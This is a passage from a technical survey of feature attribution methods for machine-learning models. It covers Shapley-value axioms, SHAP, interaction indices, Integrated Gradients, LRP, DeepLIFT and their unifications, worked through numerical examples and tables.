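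Completeness is easy to justify in a game, where the players have earned a sum that must be divided among them. For predictions, Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as part of the framing of the problem, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference from the baseline. But a user may instead want to know what happens if one feature changes. Resetting x1 to zero lowers F from 3 to 0, a drop of 3, and resetting x2 lowers it from 3 to 1, a drop of 2. Both answers are correct, but they sum to 5, so completeness rules them out as attributions.

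Linearity is the hardest of the axioms to motivate, as LAMSADE concedes. It makes sense when payoffs are expected values or when a bill covers several separate services, but playing two games together may lead to behaviour unrelated to either. Linearity is easier to justify for models. If a forest averages its trees' predictions, its attributions should be the averages of the trees' attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi add that an attribution should preserve any linear structure in the model.

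Even so, the argument holds only on the scale on which the attributions are added. Replacing F with F² preserves the order of non-negative predictions, but it changes the corner values to 0, 1, 0 and 9 and the attributions from (2, 1) to (5, 4). Feature 1's attribution falls from twice that of feature 2 to 1.25 times. Explaining a classifier involves the same choice of scale, between its probability and its log-odds.

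In 1985 Peyton Young characterised the Shapley value without assuming linearity, using completeness, symmetry and the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on its own contributions to coalitions. Lundberg and Lee built on this result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. Their main axiom, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if its contribution to every subset rises or stays the same. They also claimed that symmetry was redundant.

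That claim is false. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. For the running example, the order 1, 2 gives (1, 2) again. This method satisfies every axiom that Lundberg and Lee kept. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) restores the symmetry axiom and gives the full proof missing from the original paper. The mistake doesn't affect the SHAP formula, but without symmetry the axioms don't determine it uniquely.

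### Unique only for a given value function

The theorem is about maps from v to payoffs, but an explanation method starts from f and has to choose how to construct v. The attributions (2, 1) and (1.25, 0.75) are each the unique Shapley value of a different value function. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the usual appeal to uniqueness is meaningless because there are many possible value functions.

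They illustrate this with a linear model of diabetes progression that uses three of ten features and was fitted to data from 442 patients. Conditional removal, computed directly from the training data, gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes all ten attributions identical. The noise ensures that no two patients share a value for any feature, so fixing any one feature singles out the patient. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering therefore gets the entire change in output, and each feature comes first equally often. The axioms still hold for v, but the attributions reflect the sparsity of the data more than the model.

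If the features and the data distribution stay fixed, conditional expectations are linear in the model f, and so are the Shapley values computed from them. Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional removal violates this linearity, but their example changes the list of features between the models it adds together. The example is another failure of the dummy property, because listing an unused feature changes the attributions.

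A uniqueness theorem for baseline removal applies to f itself. When features can take any real value, infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Two more axioms narrow the choice. Affine scale invariance makes an attribution independent of units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if f never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. Subject to some technical conditions, only the Shapley value with baseline removal satisfies all six axioms. This is a better argument than the appeal to Shapley's theorem because the axioms now determine the removal rule. The result still depends on demand monotonicity, and replacing that axiom with a proportionality condition selects Integrated Gradients instead.

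### The Shapley value as a regression

The Shapley value is also the best additive approximation to v, provided one weights the subsets correctly. Consider minimising

Σ_S w(|S|)·(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φi)²

over all subsets except the empty and the full one, with the constraint that the φi sum to v(N) − v(∅). Enouen and Liu trace this form to a 1988 paper by Abraham Charnes and others. Lundberg and Lee rediscovered it and based KernelSHAP on it.

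At the minimum, moving a little credit from feature j to feature i cannot improve the fit. The move changes the fit only on subsets that contain exactly one of the two features. Setting this change to zero shows that φi − φj is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all S that contain neither feature, with weights proportional to w(|S| + 1).

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives an average of the same differences. Its weights are 1/[(d − 1)·C(d − 2, |S|)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The two averages match if

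w(s) = 1/C(d − 2, s − 1).

Both solutions then have the same differences between features and the same sum, so they are equal. Up to a constant factor, w(s) is the kernel (d − 1)/[C(d, s)·s·(d − s)] that Lundberg and Lee use.

These weights favour very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five, though this is partly offset because there are many more subsets of five. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the usual sampling scheme, which draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(d − s)] and then a random subset of that size. With ten features, size one is about 2.8 times as likely to be drawn as size five. LIME also fits an additive function to masked inputs, but it uses an exponential kernel chosen heuristically. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016)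 shows that this choice considerably changes how non-linear effects are attributed.

In the running example, the regression fits v({1}) = 1 and v({2}) = 0 with two numbers that must sum to 3. The best fit is (2, 1), which is too high by 1 for each feature alone. No additive fit can remove this error, because it comes from the interaction.

### What one number per feature hides

The linear model 2·x1 + x2 also has attributions (2, 1) at (1, 1), so the Shapley values alone do not distinguish it from F. Yet resetting x2 to zero lowers the linear model's output by 1 and F's by 2. Dividends of opposite sign can also cancel. In x1 − 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), feature 1 receives its own dividend of 1 plus half of the joint dividend of −2, so its attribution is zero, although resetting it changes the output.

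Interaction indices of order 2 report a number for each pair as well as for each feature. They all build on the discrete derivative, which measures the joint effect of i and j when the features in T are already present:

Δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The indices differ in how they combine these derivatives:

- The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single player in a random ordering and averages Δij(T) over the features T that arrive before it. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values.
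- *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages Δij(T) over the features T that arrive before both i and j. Each single feature gets only its own dividend.
- *Faith-Shap* (2022) extends the regression above by adding a term for each pair to the approximation, and keeps the Shapley weights.

The table applies the indices to the running example with baseline (0, 0). Two of the indices coincide there, because two features have no interaction larger than a pair to distribute. The last two columns therefore add the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, where the only nonzero dividend is 1 and belongs to the set of all three features.

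| Index | F: feature 1, feature 2, pair | Total | x1·x2·x3: each feature, each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2, 1, 2 | 5 | 1/3, 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 0, 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1, 0, 2 | 3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index counts the interaction of F twice, once in the single-feature values and once as a pair, so its total is 5 instead of 3. The other two indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, are complete. On the triple product, Shapley-Taylor assigns the whole dividend to the pairs, so it predicts 1/3 for any two features alone, when the true value is 0. Faith-Shap's predictions are off by 1/6 for every single feature and every pair, which halves the weighted squared error. But it gives each feature a negative value, even though no feature ever lowers the model's output.

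The natural extensions of Shapley's axioms to pairs do not single out one of these indices. *Faith-Shap* proves that its index is the only one defined by a weighted regression that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness. Shapley-Taylor is unique under a different extra requirement on how interactions above the chosen order are distributed. A user therefore has to decide whether a good fit matters more than easily read single-feature terms.

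All of the indices depend on the choice of value function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that Shapley-Taylor gives zero to features the model ignores when features are removed marginally, but not when they are removed conditionally. Enouen and Liu prove that an order-k Faith-Shap explanation mixes together all interactions among more than k features, just as the Shapley value does with all interactions among two or more.

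### Pure, partial and full effects

Many methods report one number per feature without computing Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues sort them by how much interaction they credit to a feature:

- The pure effect v({i}) − v(∅) contains only the feature's own dividend.
- The partial effect is the Shapley value, which adds an equal share of every dividend the feature takes part in.
- The full effect v(N) − v(N∖{i}) adds all of those dividends whole.

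For the running example, the three effects are:

| Effect | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal, uniform on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Partial | (2, 1) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Full | (3, 2) | (1.5, 1) |

Only the partial effects are complete. The pure effects leave out the interaction, and the full effects count it once for each feature involved, so together they count an interaction among five features five times. The numbers rise from pure to full here because the interaction is positive, and they would fall if it were negative.

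The same classification applies to global methods, which replace the prediction with the variance of the output or the model's performance on a dataset.

| What the method explains | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual predictions | Partial dependence plot, M-plot | SHAP | Occlusion, ICE curves |
| Variance of the output | Closed Sobol index | Shapley value of the variance | Total Sobol index |
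| Performance | Pure risk | SAGE | Permutation importance, conditional feature importance |

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one input changes as one feature varies. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over the data, and an M-plot is its counterpart under conditional removal. SAGE uses Shapley values to divide the model's performance among its features.

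In one of Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments, a language model scored the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. The sign changed because "but" had strong positive pairwise interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". A reader would therefore draw opposite conclusions about "but" from the pure effect alone and from the Shapley value alone. In a model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance but a large full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

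### GRANITE: regions where the methods agree

If interactions cause pure, partial and full effects to differ, one can look for regions of the input space where the interactions are small. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method in *GRANITE*. They prove that when two explanations share a removal rule, the difference between their values for a feature is a weighted sum of the dividends of larger sets containing that feature. When the explanations differ only in whether removal is marginal or conditional, the gap comes from the difference between the marginal and conditional distributions of the absent features.

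Their example is the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 and x3 are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and x4 varies around x3. Over the whole input space, feature 1 has a pure effect of zero and a full effect of 3·x1·x2. Splitting the inputs by the value of x2 makes both effects 3·x1 where x2 = 1 and −3·x1 where x2 = −1. Splitting by x3 removes the dependence between x3 and x4, so marginal and conditional removal agree too.

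GRANITE searches for such splits with a decision tree. At each node it tries up to 40 thresholds per feature, recomputes the explanations within the two regions, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It stops at a set depth or when a region would hold fewer than 20 data points, then prunes splits that bring too little benefit. The search compares pure and full effects, which need far fewer values of v than Shapley values do. Reducing the gap between pure and full effects also brings the partial effects closer.

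The main experiments use hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 2011 and 2012, with ten features for time and weather. On a gradient-boosted model, GRANITE first separated working days from other days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, but the overall partial dependence plot had averaged the two patterns together. Herbinger and colleagues then measured how much disagreement remained on test data for boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. The ranges below cover these three models, with each result averaged over five runs.

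| Methods compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and pure risk | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| M-plots and partial dependence | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels of splits produce up to eight regions, so the user reads up to eight explanations instead of one. The splits also move the interaction into the definition of the regions. In the illustration, x2 is constant within each region and gets an attribution of zero there, even though it determines the sign of x1's effect. A user who reads only the attributions will miss this.

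Herbinger and colleagues note that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth interactions may need many regions. In the running example, which has a smooth interaction, the pure and full effects at (1, 1) differ by 0.5 for each feature under uniform features and marginal removal. Splitting at x2 = 1/2 reduces this gap to 0.25, and splitting the upper half again at x2 = 3/4 reduces it to 0.125. Each further split halves the gap, so no finite number of splits closes it.

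## Gradients, path integrals and backward propagation rules

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every subset of features, which is infeasible for an image with 10,000 pixels. For a neural network, computing the gradient takes less computation. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of f, one per feature, and the software that trains networks computes all of them in a single backward pass. Gradient methods turn these derivatives into attributions, while backward propagation rules change the backward pass itself.

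### Four gradient methods

Let ∂i f(z) be the derivative of f with respect to feature i at the point z. Four common attributions for feature i are:

- Gradient: ∂i f(x).
- Gradient times input: xi·∂i f(x).
- SmoothGrad: the average of ∂i f(x + ε) over random noise ε with mean zero.
- Integrated Gradients: (xi − x′i)·∫₀¹ ∂i f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, which is the feature's distance from the baseline times its average slope along the straight line from x′ to x.

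The gradient of the running example is (1 + 2·x2, 2·x1), or (3, 2) at (1, 1). Both inputs equal 1, so gradient times input is also (3, 2). These attributions sum to 5, although the prediction is 3. Each partial derivative holds the other input fixed at its full value, so gradient times input credits each feature with the whole product term.

Integrated Gradients avoids this double counting. At the point (t, t) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is (1 + 2t, 2t), and averaging over t gives (2, 1). These attributions sum to 3 and equal the Shapley values.

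SmoothGrad gives (3, 2) again, because the gradient of F is linear in the inputs and the noise averages out. The method is meant for rougher functions. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) attributes large fluctuations in the gradients of neural networks to the networks' non-linearity. SmoothGrad smooths these fluctuations, and with Gaussian noise this amounts to fitting a linear model around x.

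A gradient can also be zero where the feature mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the most common non-linear step in neural networks. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x′ = 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in input, 2, by the average slope between the baseline and x = 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of that interval and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2·(1/2) = 1.

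Slopes and contributions can rank features differently, as the earlier linear model showed, and each has its own use. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments whose future value is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. An investor can use the gradient, (1.05, 10), to decide where to put the next dollar. The contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, add up to the total future value.

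### Why Integrated Gradients is complete

Let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the model's output after a fraction t of the way from baseline to input. By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σi (xi − x′i)·∂i f(x′ + t(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions on the right, so the method is complete. The same equation expresses f(x) as f(x′) plus a weighted sum of the differences between the input's features and the baseline's, with weights that depend on x. Some self-explaining models use this form.

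The proof needs derivatives at almost every point of the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that derivatives exist at almost every point of the input space, which doesn't guarantee this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the counterexample max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function is not differentiable where x1 = x2, which is true along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

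In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a discrepancy shows that the steps are too coarse.

### Where it differs from the Shapley value

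For the function x1·x2² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the gradient at the point (t, t) on the straight path is (t², 2t²). Averaging it over t from 0 to 1 gives the integrated gradients attribution, (1/3, 2/3). The only nonzero dividend belongs to the pair, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving (1/2, 1/2).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the general rule that, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. They consider an equal split naive for a function such as x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the total. The two methods agree on the running example because it is multilinear, so every exponent is one.

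For the earlier example (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (180, 36), which splits the output in proportion to the inputs. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), it gives everything to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both features have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

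### From cost sharing to a uniqueness claim

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the formula behind Integrated Gradients in 1974, and economists use it to divide shared costs. Let f(x) be the cost of meeting the demands x of several customers. Each customer pays their demand times its average marginal cost as all demands scale up together from zero to x. This charge equals the Integrated Gradients attribution with a baseline of zero.

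Sundararajan and colleagues used the economics literature to argue that the method is unique. Their argument starts from path methods, which replace the straight line with some other curve γ(t) from x′ to x:

φi = ∫₀¹ ∂i f(γ(t))·γi′(t) dt.

Moving the features one at a time also traces such a path, and the Shapley value averages the resulting attributions over all orders. Sundararajan and colleagues argued first that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and then that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, satisfy all these properties too.

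Both steps have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies the gap in the first step, which relies on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing. The theorem assumes that costs never decrease when demand rises and that cost shares are never negative, but neural networks satisfy neither condition. It also concerns monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction, and without Friedman's restrictions other paths become possible.

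In the running example, suppose the path goes once around the square, from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). The loop adds 2 to feature 1 and −2 to feature 2, for a total of (4, −1). These attributions still sum to 3, and the method has all four properties. Yet feature 2 gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers F on this square, a result that no average over monotone paths could produce.

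Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions if f never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, dummy and linearity are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The proof for smooth functions adds to f a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and subtracts the linear function's attributions, which are already known. Their paper left open whether every method with the original four properties is an average over paths of some kind.

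The new axiom is reasonable for inputs but not for every use of path methods. When the input moves along a straight line, the activations of a hidden layer trace a curve that may turn back. Attributing the output to hidden neurons along this curve is a useful path method.

In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry applies only when two features share both their baseline value and their input value, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, the independence from units mentioned earlier. Any baseline and input that differ in every feature can then be rescaled to (0, ..., 0) and (1, ..., 1), where symmetry forces the path to be straight.

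They give four characterisations in all:

| Condition that singles out Integrated Gradients | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | The method uses a single monotone path |
| Proportionality: if f depends only on the sum of the features, attributions with a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
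| Symmetric monotonicity: if f is nowhere steeper in feature i than another model is in feature j, then i receives no more per unit of change than j does | Linearity, completeness, dummy |
| Products of powers split in proportion to the powers | Attributions of ever better Taylor approximations approach those of f |

The result in the third row holds as stated for smooth functions, but for ReLU networks it also requires non-decreasing positivity. The second row is a repaired version of Sundararajan and Najmi's proportionality result, whose proof had the same gap as the first step above.

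These theorems are sound, but they are only as convincing as their axioms. Requiring the last condition comes close to assuming the result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for money than for model inputs. Adding up the dollars that each participant invests gives a meaningful total, but adding an age to an income does not.

### What justifies the path and the baseline?

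The arguments for the straight path are that it is symmetric, does not depend on units and needs far fewer evaluations than an average over many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that Shapley values require unrealistic inputs, because they take some features from the input and the rest from the baseline. For a photograph with a black baseline, by contrast, the straight path passes only through darkened copies of it.

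A darkened photograph may still be unlike the images the network was trained on. For that reason, or to reduce noise, other researchers have used paths that are not straight. Some paths gradually sharpen a blurred image, while others use a generative model or adapt to the gradients along the way. Adaptive paths do not preserve linearity. Because the path depends on the model, adding two models' attributions need not give the attributions for the combined model.

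Averaging gradients along a path doesn't guarantee stable attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks a small change in the input can cause a disproportionate change in Integrated Gradients. For smoother models, they show that the attribution of feature i changes at a rate of at most M + wL/2, where M is an upper bound on the slope in feature i, L is an upper bound on the rate at which the gradient changes, and w is the width of the feature's range.

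The axioms don't determine the baseline, since the theorems hold for any x′. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a prediction near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero prediction alone is not enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and its features would then show up in the attributions. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word.

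Even a sensible baseline can leave relevant features without attribution. With a black baseline, every black pixel has xi − x′i = 0 and gets no attribution, even if it is part of the object being classified, such as a blackbird. One remedy is to average the attributions over several baselines, for instance black and white images or a sample of training images. The attributions then sum to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction. For the running example, averaging over baselines drawn uniformly from the unit square gives (1.25, 0.75). These are the Shapley values under marginal removal, because the two methods agree for each baseline separately.

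### Two backward rules, step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start from the output and divide it among the neurons one layer at a time. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2), and the output

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1).

At the input (3, 1), the hidden values are 3 and 1, and the output is ReLU(1) = 1.

In LRP, each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to its weighted sum. This means dividing by the sum, so the common ε-rule adds a small number ε to the sum's size to avoid dividing by zero.

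1. The output neuron has relevance 1 and a weighted sum of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. It passes 3 to h1 and −1 to h2, and the constant (the bias) absorbs the remaining −1.
2. Each hidden neuron has a single input and passes everything on, so the attributions are (3, −1).

DeepLIFT also runs the network on a baseline and divides the change in output among the inputs. With the baseline (0, 0), the output neuron's weighted sum is −1 and its output is 0.

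1. Between baseline and input, the weighted sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so each unit of change in the sum counts for 1/2.
2. h1 rises by 3 and receives 3/2. h2 rises by 1 with weight −1 and receives −1/2.
3. The hidden neurons pass these values on, so the attributions are (1.5, −0.5).

Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule of LRP and the basic "Rescale" form of DeepLIFT are both ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. The usual backward pass multiplies by the slope σ′(z) at each non-linear step σ. The ε-rule uses σ(z)/z instead, then multiplies the final result by the input x. DeepLIFT uses (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′), where z′ is the value of z at the baseline input x′, then multiplies the final result by x − x′.

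For ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which is the slope. On ReLU networks the ε-rule therefore reduces to gradient times input when ε is negligible. DeepLIFT does too if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, because then every z′ is zero. Under the same conditions, Integrated Gradients also equals gradient times input, because scaling the input up from zero scales every neuron by the same factor, so no ReLU switches and the gradient is constant along the line.

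The pattern does not hold for other non-linear steps. The sigmoid function equals 1/2 at zero, so σ(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its attributions on a few features. In their tests, DeepLIFT was usually a good, fast approximation of Integrated Gradients, but it failed on networks that multiply neurons together, where it is also not complete.

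The substitutions can also cost implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare A with a second network,

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)),

which gives the same output on every input. The attributions at (3, 1) are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, biases absorb relevance | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, biases left out of the division | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
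| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In this example, LRP depends on the implementation if it redistributes the biases' share of the relevance to the inputs, which makes the attributions complete. If it leaves that share with the biases, the rule equals gradient times input and inherits its implementation invariance, but the attributions sum to 2 instead of 1.

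### Rules that forget the later layers

Some older rules discard negative values during the backward pass. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU that was inactive in the forward pass. DeconvNet blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative, and guided backpropagation does both. In network A, the signal arriving at h2 is −1, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give x2 an attribution of zero, although raising x2 lowers the output.

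Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produce sharp images that look convincing. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), by Nie and colleagues, proved that both methods essentially recover part of the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019) gives a more general reason. A backward rule multiplies the output by one matrix per layer, and some rules use matrices without negative entries. Products of many such matrices tend towards a matrix whose columns are all proportional. For example, in the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the ratio of the first column's two entries is 2. It falls to 1.25 in the matrix's square and 1.08 in its cube, while the same ratio in the second column rises from 0.5 towards 1. Once the columns are nearly proportional, the later layers and the class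 being explained change little more than the overall scale of the heatmap. Gradients avoid this because their matrices contain both positive and negative entries.

A later survey, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), reports that the proof about image recovery made researchers more cautious with these methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the earlier theories describe known failures but predict no new ones. It proposes reading the heatmaps as the input information used in the decision instead of as scores for the inputs. Read this way, the heatmaps are useful, but they are not attributions in the sense of assigning a contribution to each feature.

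### Taylor terms as a common currency

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) compare methods by how they share out the terms of a Taylor expansion. Around a baseline of zero, the expansion of f is a constant plus terms of the form c·x1^κ1·...·xd^κd. Each term belongs to the set of features whose powers κi are above zero. Deng and colleagues prove that the terms belonging to a set S add up to the dividend of S under baseline removal. Fumagalli and colleagues later identified these sums with the parts of the baseline functional decomposition.

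Taylor terms are therefore finer than dividends. The terms x1·x2² and x1²·x2 both belong to the pair {1, 2}. The Shapley value depends only on their sum, while Integrated Gradients treats them differently. For a term that involves |S| features, four of the methods give feature i these shares:

| Method | Share of the term | x1·x2² at (1, 1) | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
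| Gradient times input | κi | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Shapley value | 1/\|S\| | (1/2, 1/2) | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | κi/(κ1 + ... + κd) | (1/3, 2/3) | (2, 1) |

The second row differs from the paper's account, in which gradient times input keeps only a first-order term. That account is true of a linear formula built from the gradient at the input. In the expansion around the baseline, the first-order terms of the running example are (1, 0), and gradient times input gives (3, 2) because it multiplies each term of the expansion by κi.

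Deng and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair division. A feature should receive all of its independent effect, only the features taking part in an interaction should share its effect, and their shares should add up to that full effect. Occlusion fails the last condition because it counts interactions more than once. Occluding whole patches of an image also fails the second, since a pixel gets credit for its neighbours' interactions even when it takes no part in them. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three, so the conditions do not determine whether an interaction should be split equally or proportionally.

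The paper also lists the same shares for DeepLIFT as for Integrated Gradients. This is correct for a single neuron, because both methods divide the change in its output in proportion to the changes in its weighted inputs. With several layers the shares can differ. In Network B, DeepLIFT gives (2, −1) and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5).

The framework requires f to equal its Taylor series, but ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks. Deng and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, the smooth function log(1 + e^z), but its series around zero converges only for |z| < π. The unification is therefore exact for polynomials and other functions that equal their Taylor series, and only a guide for real networks.

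### The backward pass as a game

Taylor terms describe what a method returns but not how the calculation runs through the network. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes that calculation as a game between two players who move from the output towards the input. One player gains from positive contributions to the output and the other from negative ones. Neither player is a feature, unlike the players in Shapley's theory.

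In the first version, the player whose turn it is decides at each neuron whether to stop or continue, and the best choice is to continue exactly when the neuron is active. Play then moves to a random neuron in the layer below, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each step also multiplies the value of the route by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights, which cancels the effect of splitting the probability. The gradient for feature i is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn. In network A at (3, 1), one route of weight 1 reaches x1 on the first player's turn and another reaches x2 on the opponent's turn, so the gradient is (1, −1).

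A second version reproduces the αβ family of LRP rules, which handle positive and negative contributions separately. With a_i the activation of neuron i and w_ij its weight into neuron j, the rule is

R_i = Σj (α·[a_i·w_ij]⁺/P_j − β·[a_i·w_ij]⁻/N_j)·R_j.

Here R is relevance, [u]⁺ and [u]⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of u, and P_j and N_j are the totals of these parts over all inputs of neuron j, including its bias. The usual condition α − β = 1 is meant to preserve the total relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions, and the result for network A is (1, 0).

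In this game the players choose the next neuron themselves, and a bonus for randomness, whose size is set by a temperature τ, keeps them from always taking the best route. The chance of choosing a neuron is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 these chances are the fractions in the αβ rule, and by the theorem the game then returns exactly the LRP attributions on a ReLU network. Lower temperatures favour the strongest route. Two neurons with contributions of 4 and 1 have chances of 80% and 20% at τ = 1, but 94% and 6% at τ = 1/2.

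Such changes to the game produce new backward rules. *Playing the Network Backward* tests one on ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers, using 565 images with known object outlines. The rule sets τ = 0.4 and penalizes uncertain attention scores.

| Measure | Plain αβ rule | Modified rule | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution inside the object (higher is better) | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
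| Score after removing top-ranked pixels (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.48 | 6.43 |
| Largest change under small input noise (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.729 | 0.208 |

The modified rule is better at outlining the object and worse at finding the pixels that the prediction depends on. A network may well use the background, so agreement with a human outline is weak evidence that an attribution is right. The theorems don't establish that an attribution is right either. They show that known rules are equilibria of certain games, but the paper acknowledges that other games could describe the same network. The theorems apply to attention layers only if the attention pattern is held fixed.

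The game does help explain why heatmaps can stay similar when the model is damaged. In a standard test, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and check whether its heatmaps change. On ViT-B/16, the plain αβ rule did worst of all the methods, with a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value between the heatmaps before and after full randomisation. The distribution over routes, however, had moved about as far from the original as the distributions of two fully random networks are from each other. A heatmap adds up all the routes that end at the same pixel, so two very different calculations can produce similar heatmaps.

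## Attribution as approximation and as integration

Taylor terms and games describe how particular methods divide an output among the features. Two broader accounts cover both gradient and removal methods. In one, an attribution consists of the coefficients of a simple model that approximates f around the input. In the other, it is a weighted total of f's values over the input space, with weights that may be negative.

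### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, specify an explanation by three choices:

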